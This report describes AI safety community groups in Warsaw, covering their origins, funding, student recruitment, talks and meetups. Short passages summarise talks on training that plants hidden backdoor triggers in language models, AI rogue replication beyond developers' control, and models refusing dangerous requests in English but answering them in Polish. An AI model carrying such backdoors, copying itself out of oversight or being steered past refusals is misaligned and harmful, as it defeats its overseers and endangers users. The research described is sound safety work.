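# AI safety groups in Warsaw: Effective Altruism Warsaw, AI Safety Poland and the student groups

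## The Warsaw groups, how they began and how they are funded

A few small groups in Warsaw try to interest people in the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and help some of them find work on reducing those risks. Effective Altruism Warsaw is a city group that meets once a month. Students run another group at the University of Warsaw. AI Safety Poland is a national organisation that holds events in Warsaw and other large cities. It grew out of the Polish effective altruism foundation, Fundacja Efektywny Altruizm (EA Poland in English). At the end of 2025 the foundation had two full-time posts, and almost everyone else in this network was a volunteer.

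Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and many of them prioritise the dangers of AI. AI safety is research, policy and organising meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, above all from very capable future ones. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The groups are motivated by worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. AI Safety Poland argues on its website that AI systems far smarter than people may arrive soon, that their goals may conflict with human ones, that the result could be extinction, and that humanity has no real plan to avert it. The groups respond with field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of people in a field rather than doing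 its research.

### From a first meetup to EAGxWarsaw

The earliest Polish EA meetup that the organisers know of took place in 2014, according to EA Poland (2023). A group formed in Kraków the next year, and the foundation dates from 2018. The community went dormant twice in the decade before 2023, each time, the organisers say, because the people who ran it could no longer do so.

The current period of activity began in 2022. That October, EA Poland surveyed everyone it could reach, and the organisers concluded from the 130 replies that the country had enough interested people to support a conference. Over the following months they revived the dormant groups in Warsaw and Kraków, started one in Wrocław and officially registered the student group at the University of Warsaw, which had six coordinators. By the summer of 2023 EA Poland had three employees (1.5 full-time equivalents) and about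 30 volunteers. It counted about 60 people as highly engaged, including most of the volunteers.

EA Poland's work included AI safety from early on. It helped start two online groups, one on technical AI safety that met weekly and one on AI governance (the laws and institutions that steer AI) that met twice a month. Volunteers also ran reading courses on both subjects, using the syllabuses of AI Safety Fundamentals, a widely used introductory course, and held a three-day boot camp on governance. In November 2023, EA Poland told a sceptical reader that coordinating AI safety took up to 10% of co-director Chris Szulc's time and almost none of other staff members', and credited volunteers with most of the progress.

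In June 2023 Warsaw hosted EAGxWarsaw, the first Polish edition of EAGx, a series of regional EA conferences. It drew 250 people, about 100 of them from the Polish community. Only about ten of those 100 had never dealt with EA Poland before. The conference was mainly useful for bringing together people who already shared the interest but had often not met, as the organisers also said afterwards.

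After the conference, EA Poland returned to the problem of dormancy. It planned to prepare successors for the main organisers and to try field-building around particular subjects such as AI safety, animal welfare and policy. It assumed that people who share a specific interest will keep meeting even if the general EA community falls apart. EA Poland wrote that, in the best case, it would have independent groups of this kind by 2025.

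### The monthly group in Warsaw

Effective Altruism Warsaw, the simplest of these organisations, meets once a month and announces its meetings on Facebook and the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Between meetings, members talk in a channel on the national community's Slack. One volunteer, Kacper Łepecki, had run the meetings for more than two years by late 2025.

Its size appears to have changed little. At the end of 2024, EA Poland (2024) counted about nine regulars in Warsaw and seven in Kraków, with newcomers every month, and set a target of 30–50% growth in attendance at local events. A year later, Chris Szulc (2025) reported in *State of EA Poland in 2025, Goals for 2026, and Funding Opportunity* that 10 to 15 people attended the monthly Warsaw meeting. Because the first figure counts only regulars and the second counts everyone who comes, they don't show how much the group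 grew. As evidence of progress towards the target, Szulc instead cited Strategie Dobra, a half-day event in Warsaw about high-impact careers, which drew 45 people, compared with 20 to 30 at its yearly predecessors.

### How AI Safety Poland formed

A group called AI Safety Polska first appeared around November 2024. EA Poland announced it in two lines, thanking the volunteers Marcel, for agreeing to coordinate, and Jakub, for the website. In the same report, EA Poland noted that Piotr Zaborszczyk, an organiser in Warsaw, had received a separate grant for field-building there. The new group seems to have achieved little for most of the following year. Szulc set no goals for it in 2025 because he expected it to run mostly on its own.

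AI Safety Poland (2026), the group's own account, also begins with Marcel Windys and Jakub Nowak, who opened a Slack workspace with Szulc's support. It gained momentum when two researchers joined. Jakub Kryś, who works in London for SaferAI, which studies AI risk, began to offer career advice to Poles who wanted to enter the field. Patryk Wielopolski, who first came to the group as one of the people Kryś advised, has a doctorate in AI and good connections among Polish academics and machine-learning specialists. The larger programme started on 23 October 2025, when Kryś gave the first of the group's online talks (AI Safety Poland, 2025).

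By the end of 2025 the four had divided the work. Kryś gave career advice and ran the online talks with Wielopolski, who also handled outreach and meetups. Nowak maintained the website, and Windys ran the Slack workspace and local meetings. This was a broader base than one coordinator and a web page, but most of the activity still depended on four people, two of whom soon had jobs elsewhere in AI safety. Kryś went to SaferAI, and Wielopolski to MATS, a selective international programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. The Polish community had twice gone quiet when a few organisers stepped back, and nothing in the group's structure yet prevents that from happening again.

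### Who answers to whom

EA Poland is the central organisation. Under rules it adopted in 2022–23, its active members (employees, volunteers, interns and the organisers of groups and projects) elect a supervisory board that supports and evaluates the directors. The Warsaw city group belongs to the EA Poland community but is not a department of the foundation, and the student group is registered separately at the university.

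AI Safety Poland is less closely tied to EA Poland than its origin suggests. In spring 2026 EA Poland was its fiscal sponsor, a registered organisation that holds money and signs documents for a project with no legal entity. This formally made AI Safety Poland one of EA Poland's projects, but Szulc wrote that the group's organisers carried out the main activities. He said EA Poland had incubated the group, helped to pay for the website and started the career advice. For 2026 he expected to give the organisers no more than two to four hours a week, mostly for advice on strategy, publicity and help with fundraising. Szulc also names Jakub Nowak as one of the three members of EA Poland's supervisory board. Nowak became executive director of AI Safety Poland a few months later, and if he kept both roles, he was helping to oversee his own project's sponsor.

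AI Safety Poland wrote that the sponsorship seemed to work fine, but it planned to set up its own legal entity in the second half of 2026. One reason was that Polish charities can claim many free services, some of which allow only one account per organisation, so a project under another charity's name may miss out. The other was that people who do not know the EA movement might wonder why EA Poland's name was on the documents. Szulc had complained a few months earlier about occasional articles that present EA as the philosophy of Silicon Valley insiders, and a separate name may also help the group avoid that reputation. EA Poland had already spun off its donation platform, Więcej Dobra, as an independent charity that won grants of its own.

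By the middle of 2026 the organisers were using a new name, "Fundacja AI Safety Poland". *Save the Date!* (2026), AI Safety Poland's announcement of a one-day conference in Warsaw on 24 October, lists the host under that name, together with the University of Warsaw student group. "Fundacja" means "foundation", and a Polish foundation comes into legal existence only when a court enters it in the national register. The new name fits the plan for a separate entity, but it is weak evidence that the court had made the entry, and the announcement gives no register number.

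### The plan and its Polish part

AI Safety Poland's theory of change, its account of how its activities should lead to its goal, has three steps. The organisers look for talented people, try to convince them that the risk from AI is high and neglected (meaning that too few people work on it), and help them learn the skills they need to move into AI safety research or governance. For the last step, they rely mostly on existing international programmes and fellowships, unless the group grows large enough to run similar ones itself. The organisers say they hope this will reduce the risk from AI.

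The plan is narrower than the four aims on AI Safety Poland's website, which are to get Polish decision-makers to treat AI risk as a serious problem, improve collaboration between Polish and foreign AI organisations, increase funding for technical safety research, and increase the number of people in Poland who do it. The three steps serve the fourth aim directly, and the others only if the people who change careers go on to pursue them. They may not achieve the fourth either, because someone who enters the field through a foreign programme may well end up working abroad. EA Poland's research coordinator moved to Brussels to work on AI governance, and the foundation counted the move among its successes.

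The organisers acknowledge that the scheme is what one would expect from field-builders in any European country without much global influence in AI. They are still thinking through three possible local advantages: closeness to European Union policy-making, a strong pool of technical talent, and contacts across Central and Eastern Europe.

The claim about talent has the best evidence. Over 34 editions of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, Poles won 123 medals, by EA Poland's count second only to China. Medals show ability, but the plan also requires interest in AI safety. In 2023 the foundation hoped to bring five to ten of these medallists into an introductory AI safety course, and its next two annual reports give no result. Poland shares its access to EU policy with 26 other member states. Szulc thinks Polish citizens could help shape rules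 for 450 million people, but admits he does not know how likely they are to sway policy through public consultations. As for the regional network, every in-person meetup that AI Safety Poland listed for early 2026 took place in a Polish city.

EA Poland used to cite low costs as another reason to donate. In its 2023 funding appeal, it said that Poland was still cheap, so a donor could draw talented people into important work for less than in Western Europe, but that this would not last.

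### The money

That appeal came after the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to EA community projects and had paid for EA Poland's growth, refused to extend its grant. The fund made this decision three months after EAGxWarsaw and cited its own tight budget. Meta Charity Funders, a circle of donors, also declined to give EA Poland priority. In November 2023 EA Poland had three staff and enough money for two more months.

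EA Poland asked the public for small monthly donations. The organisers wrote that if donors closed the funding gap for 2024, there was a more than 90% chance that they would reach a viable income for at least one full-time post and avoid such crises in future. One reader objected that five strategies at once were too many for such a small organisation. EA Poland replied that after little more than a year of work it lacked the data to choose between them, so it was testing each on a limited scale, with volunteers doing much of the work. Another reader proposed that funders stop paying for community-building that achieves less per dollar than extra advertising for 80,000 Hours, a well-known EA career-advice organisation. EA Poland's later reports include counts of downloads, meetings and career changes, but no comparison with advertising for 80,000 Hours.

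The foundation survived, but its staff shrank from two and two-thirds full-time posts in November 2023 to two and a third in September 2024, and to two in January 2025, when one of its co-directors stepped down for lack of funds. Donations from regular supporters were close to nothing in 2023 but covered more than a quarter of salaries in 2025. One wealthy donor paid for about 8%. Grants also came from EA Funds (the organisation that includes the Infrastructure Fund), the animal charity Anima International and Coefficient Giving (the large American grant-maker formerly named Open Philanthropy).

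Szulc set a budget of $72,500 for 2026 to cover the two posts, including taxes and social insurance, as well as accounting and software. He asked donors for the $20,000 still missing. Funding was less secure than that gap suggests, because he also wrote that only about 0.7 of a full-time post was secure for the whole year. Two of the grants were due to end in December 2025, and the rest of the budget presumably depended on their renewal. Two years after the forecast, the foundation was still operating and had many more small donors, but it did not quite have a dependable income for one post and had raised nothing from outside the EA movement in 2025. EA Poland had also gained the status of a public benefit organisation, which lets Polish taxpayers direct 1.5% of their income tax to it. Szulc expected the first results from this new source in August 2026.

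AI Safety Poland has far less funding. Its one reported grant is $4,800 from BlueDot Impact, the organisation behind the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, which approved the request in under two hours. AI Safety Poland planned to spend most of it on five local meetups in the first half of 2026, at most $960 each. The organisers paid the other costs themselves, except where partners covered a meetup. They described themselves as unpaid volunteers. This apparently included Nowak, who became half-time executive director for an initial six months, until the end of September 2026. Nowak might then continue full-time if the work suited both sides and the group found the money.

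AI Safety Poland's best prospect for funding was Coefficient Giving, which in 2026 invited proposals from organisations that help people into high-impact careers. The group planned to apply in the second quarter with a proposal centred on its career advice. On 27 August, Coefficient Giving announced in *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) that it was giving about $13 million to 28 organisations, well above its first estimate of $5 million. It expected its other funds to support up to 16 more, so at most about one in eleven of the 474 applications succeeded. The totals don't show whether AI Safety Poland applied or won a grant. The group also appears to have made no public statement since September on whether Nowak stayed on as director.

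## Recruiting students at Warsaw's universities

AI Safety Poland's plan begins with finding talented people, and Warsaw's universities are an obvious place to look. Piotr Zaborszczyk, a former programmer, made the fullest case for recruiting there in a 2024 proposal now titled *Reach the university that trained close to 20% of OpenAI early employees*. He posted it on Manifund, a website where people publicly ask donors to fund their projects. He wrote that 10 of the first 50 employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, were Polish, and that most of the ten came from the University of Warsaw. He added that no AI safety organisation was trying to reach the university's students, and asked for money to do so himself for one semester.

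### The argument from Polish talent

The figure of ten comes from the recollection of one OpenAI researcher, Szymon Sidor, who said at a University of Warsaw event in May 2023 that the company had about 10 Poles among 50 employees in its early days, according to The Recursive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023). The article does not report where the ten had studied, and Zaborszczyk gave no other source for the claim that most came from one university.

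Employees' biographies support that claim only in part. In the University of Warsaw's *Dr Wojciech Zaremba visits Poland*, the rector counts Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, among the university's graduates. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, earned a computer science degree there before his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, according to Science in Poland's *Polish computer scientist announced chief scientist OpenAI*. But Sidor graduated from Cambridge and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to IDEAS NCBR (2023), the research centre that hosted the event. OpenAI introduced three more early Polish employees in its staff announcements, Marcin Andrychowicz and Rafał Józefowicz in *Team update* and Filip Wolski in *Team update August*. It described their programming contests and previous work but not their universities. Two of the six are therefore confirmed Warsaw graduates,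 and three are unknown. "Most" may well be right, but nobody has published a full list of the Polish employees and their universities.

Even if it is right, the title exaggerates. Most of ten means at least six people, or 12% of 50, and the share comes close to 20% only if nine or all ten studied in Warsaw. The title did not mislead the donors, because they gave to an earlier version of the proposal called *AI safety fieldbuilding in Warsaw, Poland (funding for 1 semester)*, though that version contained the same sentences about OpenAI. EA Poland later repeated both claims in its own appeal to donors, but it credited them to Zaborszczyk and added no further support.

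A harder problem for the argument is that early OpenAI employees mostly went to build AI systems. Their careers show that Polish graduates can get into a leading AI company, but not that they would choose safety work if someone suggested it. Tomek Korbak, whom Zaborszczyk hoped to consult, is a better example. By December 2025 Korbak had worked on safety at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI, according to AI Safety Poland (2025). He had studied cognitive science, philosophy and physics at the University of Warsaw. Zaborszczyk meant to start with the most technical students and mentioned cognitive neuroscience only as a possible later addition, so his plan might have missed someone like Korbak.

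Zaborszczyk also wrote that Poland had no AI safety organisation. That may have been true of registered bodies with staff, but EA Poland (2023) had already reported on its two online AI safety groups. When Zaborszczyk revised the proposal, he added the members of a "Polish online AI Safety reading group" to his likely collaborators. He did not mention the University of Warsaw's registered effective altruism student group. Warsaw did lack an organisation devoted to bringing its technical students into AI safety, and this narrower gap was enough to justify a small experiment.

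### What the Manifund grant produced

Zaborszczyk received $10,024 from three donations, about twice what he thought he needed for the first semester. One donor, Jay Schreiber, thought the project could be great value for money if it went well, and was convinced after a short call that Zaborszczyk would seriously try.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks, gave a small top-up for two hackathons. He suggested running a local branch of one of Apart's AI safety hackathons. Nanda did not know Zaborszczyk well and was not confident that he would carry out the plan well. But the cost was very low, and Nanda had met a surprising number of University of Warsaw graduates at places such as maths olympiads, Cambridge and the trading firm Jane Street. He also thought that hackathons give a group momentum and get its members to do practical work instead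 of only reading and philosophising. There is no sign that either hackathon took place, and Zaborszczyk did not mention them when he reported on the grant around the start of 2026.

He came from outside Warsaw and rented a small studio there. He reports spending more than half of the money on mostly unsuccessful attempts in the city. In about 15 hours at in-person AI gatherings, he found nobody who wanted to join a group about existential risk from AI. He also designed and printed leaflets, but they did not help. In October 2025 he helped to organise a panel discussion on AI safety at the University of Warsaw, choosing the four speakers and buying food, drinks and posters. Thirty people came, and one of them became an active member of his online communities.

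By then he had moved most of his effort online. He had written in his proposal that complete failure was impossible because he could always message every student directly, and from late June 2025 his main method was close to this last resort. He messaged more than 20,000 people in Facebook groups about AI and student life, and 160 of them (at most 0.8%) expressed an interest in AI safety and joined a group chat. The messages took over 200 hours, or about an hour and a quarter per recruit, and he spent another 200 hours or so over five months keeping the discussion going.

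Zaborszczyk found that most members only wanted to read or exchange a few messages. In December 2025 he opened a Discord server, which had 80 members when he reported. He had also brought about 50 people into AI Safety Poland's Slack, although he thought that group was too timid about extinction risk. Szulc counted 191 members in the Slack in late 2025, so Zaborszczyk may have recruited up to a quarter of them.

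Cold messages clearly did better than the gatherings. At the online rate, 15 hours would have produced about 12 recruits, so bad luck alone is unlikely to explain why the gatherings produced none. But the online request was less demanding, because it is easier to tell a stranger on Facebook that AI safety sounds interesting than to agree in person to join a group about human extinction. The panel's 3% is hard to compare with either result, because Zaborszczyk counted only people who became active in his own communities. His figures would leave out a student who went from the panel to the university group or a career adviser.

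Zaborszczyk's proposal aimed to give skilled technical students their first contact with AI safety and, ideally, prepare them for programmes ranging from ML4Good, a bootcamp for beginners, to the much more selective MATS. None of these numbers measure whether it did. He did not report how many of the 160 were students, how many lived in Warsaw, or whether anyone applied to a programme. The chat, the Discord server and the Slack recruits may also overlap, so adding them together could count some people more than once.

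He had also planned a university group with regular meetings, but he did not list one among his results. He had thought the most likely obstacle would be a faculty member trying to keep him away from students, but he reported no such opposition, only a lack of interest. He worked at least 500 hours on field-building, supported partly by rent from apartments he owned, and estimated that he would have done less than half as much without the grant. He has since turned mainly to writing a book but has kept the Discord server open.

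### The University of Warsaw student group

The effective altruism student group, SKN EA UW, already had the formal place at the university that Zaborszczyk lacked. SKN stands for *studenckie koło naukowe*, roughly "student research club", the usual form of academic student society in Poland. AI safety is only one of the group's subjects.

On 10 April 2025 the group hosted an introductory talk on AI safety by the researcher Jan Betley at the Faculty of Mathematics, Informatics and Mechanics, a good place to find the kind of student Zaborszczyk had in mind. Entry was free, and the organisers also advertised the talk on Crossweb, a Polish site for technology events (*AI Safety*, 2025), so the audience may have included people who were not students. No attendance figure seems to exist.

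Szulc reported that about 30 people attended an AI safety event organised by the group at the University of Warsaw in 2025. This was probably the October panel. The attendance and the university match, and Zaborszczyk wrote that he had helped to organise the panel, which implies that he did not organise it alone. But Szulc gave neither a date nor a title, and the event could have been Betley's talk in April. It is safer not to count the 30 people twice.

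The group's other known activity is largely social. Effective Altruism UW's EA Forum page lists six past events, and the two most recent were evenings for members to get to know one another at a venue in central Warsaw. The page directs readers to Facebook for news, so it probably doesn't list everything the group does.

A two-month introduction to effective altruism at the university required much more commitment than joining a chat or attending a panel. Students received ECTS credits for it, which European universities count towards a degree. They had booked 24 of the 32 places by the end of 2024, before the course began, and 15 completed it in 2025. If nobody else enrolled, almost two-thirds of those who signed up finished, although the credits gave them a reason to stay that had nothing to do with the subject. The course covered effective altruism in general, and EA Poland did not report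 how many of the 15 took a further interest in AI.

EA Poland's Intro Fellowship is a different course with a similar name. It is an online programme of readings and discussions about effective altruism, not AI safety, and is open to people anywhere in Poland. Eleven people completed its first two editions, and a third began in July 2023 with 13 participants. EA Poland counted 10 people in 2024 and 17 in 2025. For 2026, Szulc wanted at least 40 participants over three or four editions. None of these figures measure recruitment at Warsaw's universities.

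At many universities abroad, AI safety student groups recruit mainly through an alignment fellowship, in which small groups work through a reading list over several weeks with a discussion leader. There is no public record of such a fellowship, or of a regular AI safety reading group, for students in Warsaw. AI Safety Poland's reading club is national and meets online. Students may have run something informal and advertised it only on Facebook or in private chats. Still, a student who enjoyed Betley's talk apparently had no regular course or group to join on campus, and would have had to look online or to the national organisation.

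### Workshops and plans for courses

AI Safety Poland tried a more technical approach at Warsaw University of Technology, the city's other large university for computing. On 16 December 2025 it held a four-hour workshop there with Golem, the university's AI society. The teacher was David Quarel, a doctoral student at the Australian National University who also teaches on ARENA, a training programme for technical AI safety work. Participants wrote their own version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

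GPT-2 is small and old by current standards, but it is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most modern language models. Such a model first converts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with its own number. As the model processes each position, causal attention lets it use information from earlier tokens but not later ones. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Participants built the attention mechanism by hand and learned how to turn logits into probabilities. To save time, they used a ready-made tokeniser, the component that splits up the text, and did not train the model.

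The organisers of AI Safety Poland's *Build Your Own GPT-2* (2025) wanted people who were very comfortable writing and debugging Python, and recommended up to four hours of preparation. They warned that anyone else would probably struggle and not enjoy it. The event still sold out. The event page shows that 46 people "went", but Szulc reported 30 attendees. The higher number probably includes people who registered and did not come, so 30 is the better estimate.

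This was close to what Nanda had hoped hackathons would do, since participants spent the afternoon programming. It also reached people with the skills that technical safety research requires. The exercises come from ARENA's material on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Someone could complete them out of curiosity about language models without caring about AI risk. Neither AI Safety Poland nor Szulc reported how many participants were students or what they did afterwards.

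An elective course would give students more time with the subject than one afternoon. In its plans for the second half of 2026, AI Safety Poland said it would explore partnerships with one or two universities to offer courses on AI safety. It said that many members of its community were PhDs at leading Polish technical universities and had offered to help create the materials, and that the organisation would help prepare and promote the courses. The plan did not name a university or specify Warsaw, and AI Safety Poland does not seem to have announced a course since. The earlier effective altruism course at the University of Warsaw filled three-quarters of its places before it started, which is a modest reason for optimism, although a course on AI safety may attract different students. AI Safety Poland would also first need a university willing to offer the course.

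## Meetups, online talks and reading clubs

AI Safety Poland runs a national programme of online talks, a reading club, social meetups and evenings with speakers, which is open to students who want more than an occasional campus event. Some of these involve listening at home for an hour, while others require reading a research paper in advance.

### Online talks and the reading club

The online talks are the easiest way to get involved. Every second Thursday at 6 pm, a researcher from Poland, or with links to the Polish AI community, speaks in English over Google Meet. Kryś opened the series in October 2025 by introducing newcomers to AI safety and why it might matter to them. AI Safety Poland also intended this talk as a starting point for the later, more specialised ones. In one of these, Filip Sondej spoke about unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a model without damaging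 the rest. In another, Tomek Korbak asked whether people can spot a model's misbehaviour by reading the reasoning it writes before answering.

Szulc reported an average of 25 people at the first four talks. AI Safety Poland (2026) later counted 56 sign-ups for a February talk on hacking and other offensive uses of language models, and 24 for a March talk on a lightweight filter for harmful requests. The series has also been regular. Talk number 15, AI Safety Poland's *Mathematical discovery in the age of AI* (2026), took place on 28 May, which fits a fortnightly schedule counted from early February. That regularity is probably a better sign than one large audience, because the community has twice gone dormant.

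Reading club participants read a paper beforehand, then meet online to discuss its ideas and their disagreements with them. The organisers revived the club in early 2026, and it had met twice by the time of their first quarterly report. According to AI Safety Poland's announcement, members used the third meeting to continue with a long paper on unsolved problems in AI safety, starting from its section on monitoring.

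The fifth meeting covered *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers use those predictions to train the first. AI Safety Poland asked members to read only the introduction and the part on data collection. The ninth meeting covered a recent paper that someone had requested on Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which put a model's internal activity into words.

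These three meetings had eight, seven and twelve sign-ups, with the last figure coming from AI Safety Poland. Groups of that size suit a discussion. The organisers also seem to have tried to keep the reading manageable. Before the eleventh meeting, on another long Anthropic paper, AI Safety Poland told anyone in a hurry to skip a section.

### Meeting in person

AI Safety Poland describes a networking event around the ML in PL conference in October 2025 as its first in-person meetup. But AI Safety Polska (2024), as the group was then called, had advertised an in-person meetup for December 2024, a 90-minute discussion of a paper on AI transparency. Reading the paper was optional because the organisers offered to present its main ideas. Perhaps nobody came, or the organisers later counted only events from the group's more active period.

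ML in PL, a machine-learning conference in Warsaw, had 600 to 700 participants in 2025, according to FU Berlin's *Prof. Wunder @ 'ML in Poland' Major Community Event* (2026). About 40 people came to AI Safety Poland's networking event, and 25 people who already worked with machine learning or were studying it attended a workshop on the last day of the conference. Wielopolski and Taras Kutsyk taught the workshop, which covered superposition, the tendency of a neural network to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Participants learned about sparse autoencoders, additional networks that researchers train to separate this mixture into features that are easier to interpret.

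Social meetups need no preparation. Zuzanna Topolska organised one in Warsaw on 6 January 2026 for people interested in AI safety or effective altruism. The group arranged another at the last minute for 26 March, and 13 people signed up. These evenings are separate from Effective Altruism Warsaw's monthly meetings, though some regulars probably attend both.

The evenings with speakers are larger and more formal. On 4 February 2026, AI Safety Poland held one in Warsaw with NASK, a Polish state research institute that works on computer networks, cybersecurity and AI safety. Participants had to register under their real names because reception staff would check them against a list. AI Safety Poland scheduled half an hour of networking and three half-hour talks, after which those who wanted to continue could move to a nearby venue.

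Anna Sztyber-Betley, of Warsaw University of Technology, gave the first talk, on how training can corrupt a language model. Training on a narrow and apparently harmless set of examples can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. It can also create a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour, even if neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the examples. Someone inspecting the data could therefore miss the problem.

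Piotr Kawa of the voice-technology company Resemble AI then discussed how to detect speech deepfakes, which are artificial recordings that imitate a real person's voice. He spoke about designing detectors for real conditions, because one that does well on standard test recordings may still fail on a noisy phone call or a voice from a newer generator.

The last speaker, NASK's Karolina Seweryn, covered the safety of language models in languages other than English. Developers do much of their safety training and testing in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Polish. Szymon Łukasik, director of NASK's AI Safety Research Center, also gave a University of Queensland seminar, *Thinking Globally, Testing Locally*, on testing models from a Polish perspective. Separately from the community groups, NASK and OpenAI signed an agreement on 23 October 2026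 to explore joint research on AI safety and security, according to OpenAI's announcement.

More than 35 people came to the February evening in Warsaw, and more than 90 had expressed interest. AI Safety Poland blamed the size of the venue and concluded that it needed more flexible ones. The same spring it drew about 50 people in Poznań, 85 in Kraków and 160 in Wrocław. Warsaw had the smallest audience of the four, mainly because the room was small. If people on the waiting list had been as likely to turn up as those who registered in Poznań, about 65 people would have come to a larger room, still fewer than in Kraków and far fewer than in Wrocław. In Wrocław the group shared the organising with an established local society, the Wrocław AI Team, and most of the audience were IT workers, students and researchers.

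The organisers have kept trying other formats. For a Kraków meetup on 29 June, AI Safety Poland planned five talks of exactly six minutes each, followed by joint questions and pizza. The short format makes it easier for newcomers to speak, since six minutes is enough to present an idea or an unfinished project.

### What the sign-ups measure

By the end of the first quarter of 2026, the group had recorded 959 sign-ups over 29 events, an average of 33 per event, and had 545 subscribers to its event calendar. Someone who registered for ten online talks counts as ten sign-ups, even if they attended none.

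Luma, the group's registration website, lists everyone who signed up for an event as having gone once it is over. The page for the NASK meetup showed 40 people "going" when it was full, and later showed that 40 "went". The page for the Poznań meetup shows that 69 people "went", but the organisers estimated that about 50 were there. That is a turnout of about 72%, a little better than at the GPT-2 workshop in December. If turnout at the other events was similar, the 959 sign-ups would mean roughly 600 to 700 attendances, by a much smaller number of people. The number of calendar subscribers is closer to a count of individuals, but some subscribers may never attend an event.

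The Slack workspace had 120 monthly active users by then, up from 85 in January, and 60 of them posted, but AI Safety Poland was unhappy with it. There was little activity, and most of it came from newcomers and a handful of very active members. The organisers wrote that the community "isn't compounding", meaning that new members did not lead to more conversation among the existing ones. They planned to recruit two or three people to look after particular channels, start at least two regular features that did not depend on the organisers' own posts, and try again to introduce members to one another individually. They also argued that the workspace was valuable as the only Polish-language space for AI safety online, which was wrong because Zaborszczyk's Discord server also holds its discussions in Polish.

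### How much to talk about extinction

Zaborszczyk has also criticized the group publicly. In his Manifund report, he wrote that AI Safety Poland avoided talking about existential risk and concentrated on "things like explainable AI", the study of how to show people why an AI system gave a particular answer. He thought this was a mistake but still called the group an ally.

Taken literally, the charge is false. The group's home page names human extinction as a possible result of advanced AI, but the argument comes from aisafety.info, a general introduction to the subject, so it is weak evidence of what members discuss. The talks are better evidence. Kryś's introduction covered risks to the human species from superintelligent systems. In February 2026 Jakub Growiec, an economist at SGH Warsaw School of Economics, spoke about "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability that AI causes a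 catastrophe. According to AI Safety Poland (2026), he planned to ask how much a society should pay to avoid the existential risk from an AI takeover, and whether humanity would be better off without such powerful AI. The talk on offensive uses of AI included rogue replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers outside its developers' control.

Zaborszczyk probably wrote his criticism before Growiec's talk, so he could not have taken it into account. Three of the four panellists Zaborszczyk chose for the October 2025 discussion at the University of Warsaw (Growiec, Sztyber-Betley and Jan Betley) have also given online talks for AI Safety Poland.

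His complaint is stronger if it is about emphasis. Of the nine online talks the group had listed by the end of March, only Kryś's and Growiec's dealt openly with the survival of humanity. Most of the others were about technical problems, such as how to extract information that a model has learned to hide, or whether a model can describe its own behaviour. These problems matter for controlling very capable systems, but a listener could follow these talks without thinking about extinction. The meetups covered an even broader range of subjects. None of the three talks at NASK had existential risk in its title, and the Poznań programme included chatbots' effects on people with delusions and the reliability of AI in mathematics. The workshop at ML in PL and several reading-club papers were about interpretability, which is closely related to explainable AI. Zaborszczyk may have been thinking mainly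 of conversations on Slack, which outsiders cannot check.

Zaborszczyk's failure to recruit anyone at Warsaw's AI gatherings is one of the better arguments for a broad programme. An evening on deepfakes or Polish-language models gives machine-learning specialists a professional reason to come, and gives an institute such as NASK a reason to provide the room and a speaker. These topics also fit the group's aim of getting Polish decision-makers to take AI risk seriously, because officials already have to deal with fraud and unsafe chatbots. Much of the technical work is the same whatever the motive, since a company that wants to stop customers from misusing its chatbot and a researcher who fears an AI takeover both need to know how training can corrupt a model.

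This approach is weak on the second step of the group's own plan, which is to convince talented people that the risk from AI is high and neglected. Someone who hears three good talks about present-day problems may reasonably conclude that AI safety is a normal branch of engineering with plenty of people in it. The organisers appear to have seen the need for a more direct explanation. At the Kraków and Wrocław meetups in March, Wielopolski gave a full introduction to AI safety before or alongside the specialist talks, and by Wrocław he was using the fourth version of his slides. That combination seems better than hardly mentioning extinction or asking strangers to accept the whole argument straight away. Whether it works depends on what the audience did next, which attendance figures don't show.

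### Warsaw AI Safety Day

After touring Polish cities in the first quarter, AI Safety Poland decided that one large event, modelled on the Zurich AI Safety Day, would be a better use of its effort than a handful of smaller meetups. It expected better talks, stronger participants and more useful networking. The event would go ahead only if the group found enough money, and in the spring it had not yet worked out a budget.

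The plan became Warsaw AI Safety Day, which the organisers announced for 24 October 2026, from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. They expected almost 250 researchers, builders, students and representatives of organisations, about as many people as had attended EAGxWarsaw in 2023. The University of Warsaw's effective altruism student group was co-organiser, and ML in PL was the "strategic partner". AI Safety Poland put networking ahead of lectures. It invited newcomers, organisations looking for staff, and people already in the field who wanted collaborators, mentors or a new job.

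The four evening meetups in Warsaw, Poznań, Kraków and Wrocław drew about 330 people in total, more than the organisers expected in October, and nobody had to cross the country to attend. But a single full-day event allows longer conversations and can bring together people who would otherwise never meet, such as an employer from Warsaw and a student from Wrocław. For a group that relies on foreign programmes and a small job market, a few such meetings could be more useful than a large audience for an introductory talk. The organisers have published no costs or results that would test this.

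It is unclear whether the conference took place. The announcement gave no venue or speakers, and it listed 34 people as "going" in August, before registration had properly opened. Six weeks after the planned date, there is no public report, speaker list or attendance figure. This does not prove that the organisers cancelled it, since a volunteer group may be slow to write up a conference.

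## From first interest to work in AI safety

AI Safety Poland considers career advice its most effective activity. Someone who has heard a few talks and wants to work in AI safety can apply for a career one-to-one, a private call with an adviser who knows the field. According to AI Safety Poland's *Career Mentoring*, applicants fill in a form about their background and goals, then have a 30-minute video call about what to do next, which skills to learn and which openings might suit them. The adviser may refer them to a training programme or introduce them to people in Poland or elsewhere in Europe. After 6 to 12 months, they can arrange another call to discuss their progress. The service is mainly for students, people early in their careers and researchers in other areas, but anyone seriously interested can apply.

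### What 15 calls can show

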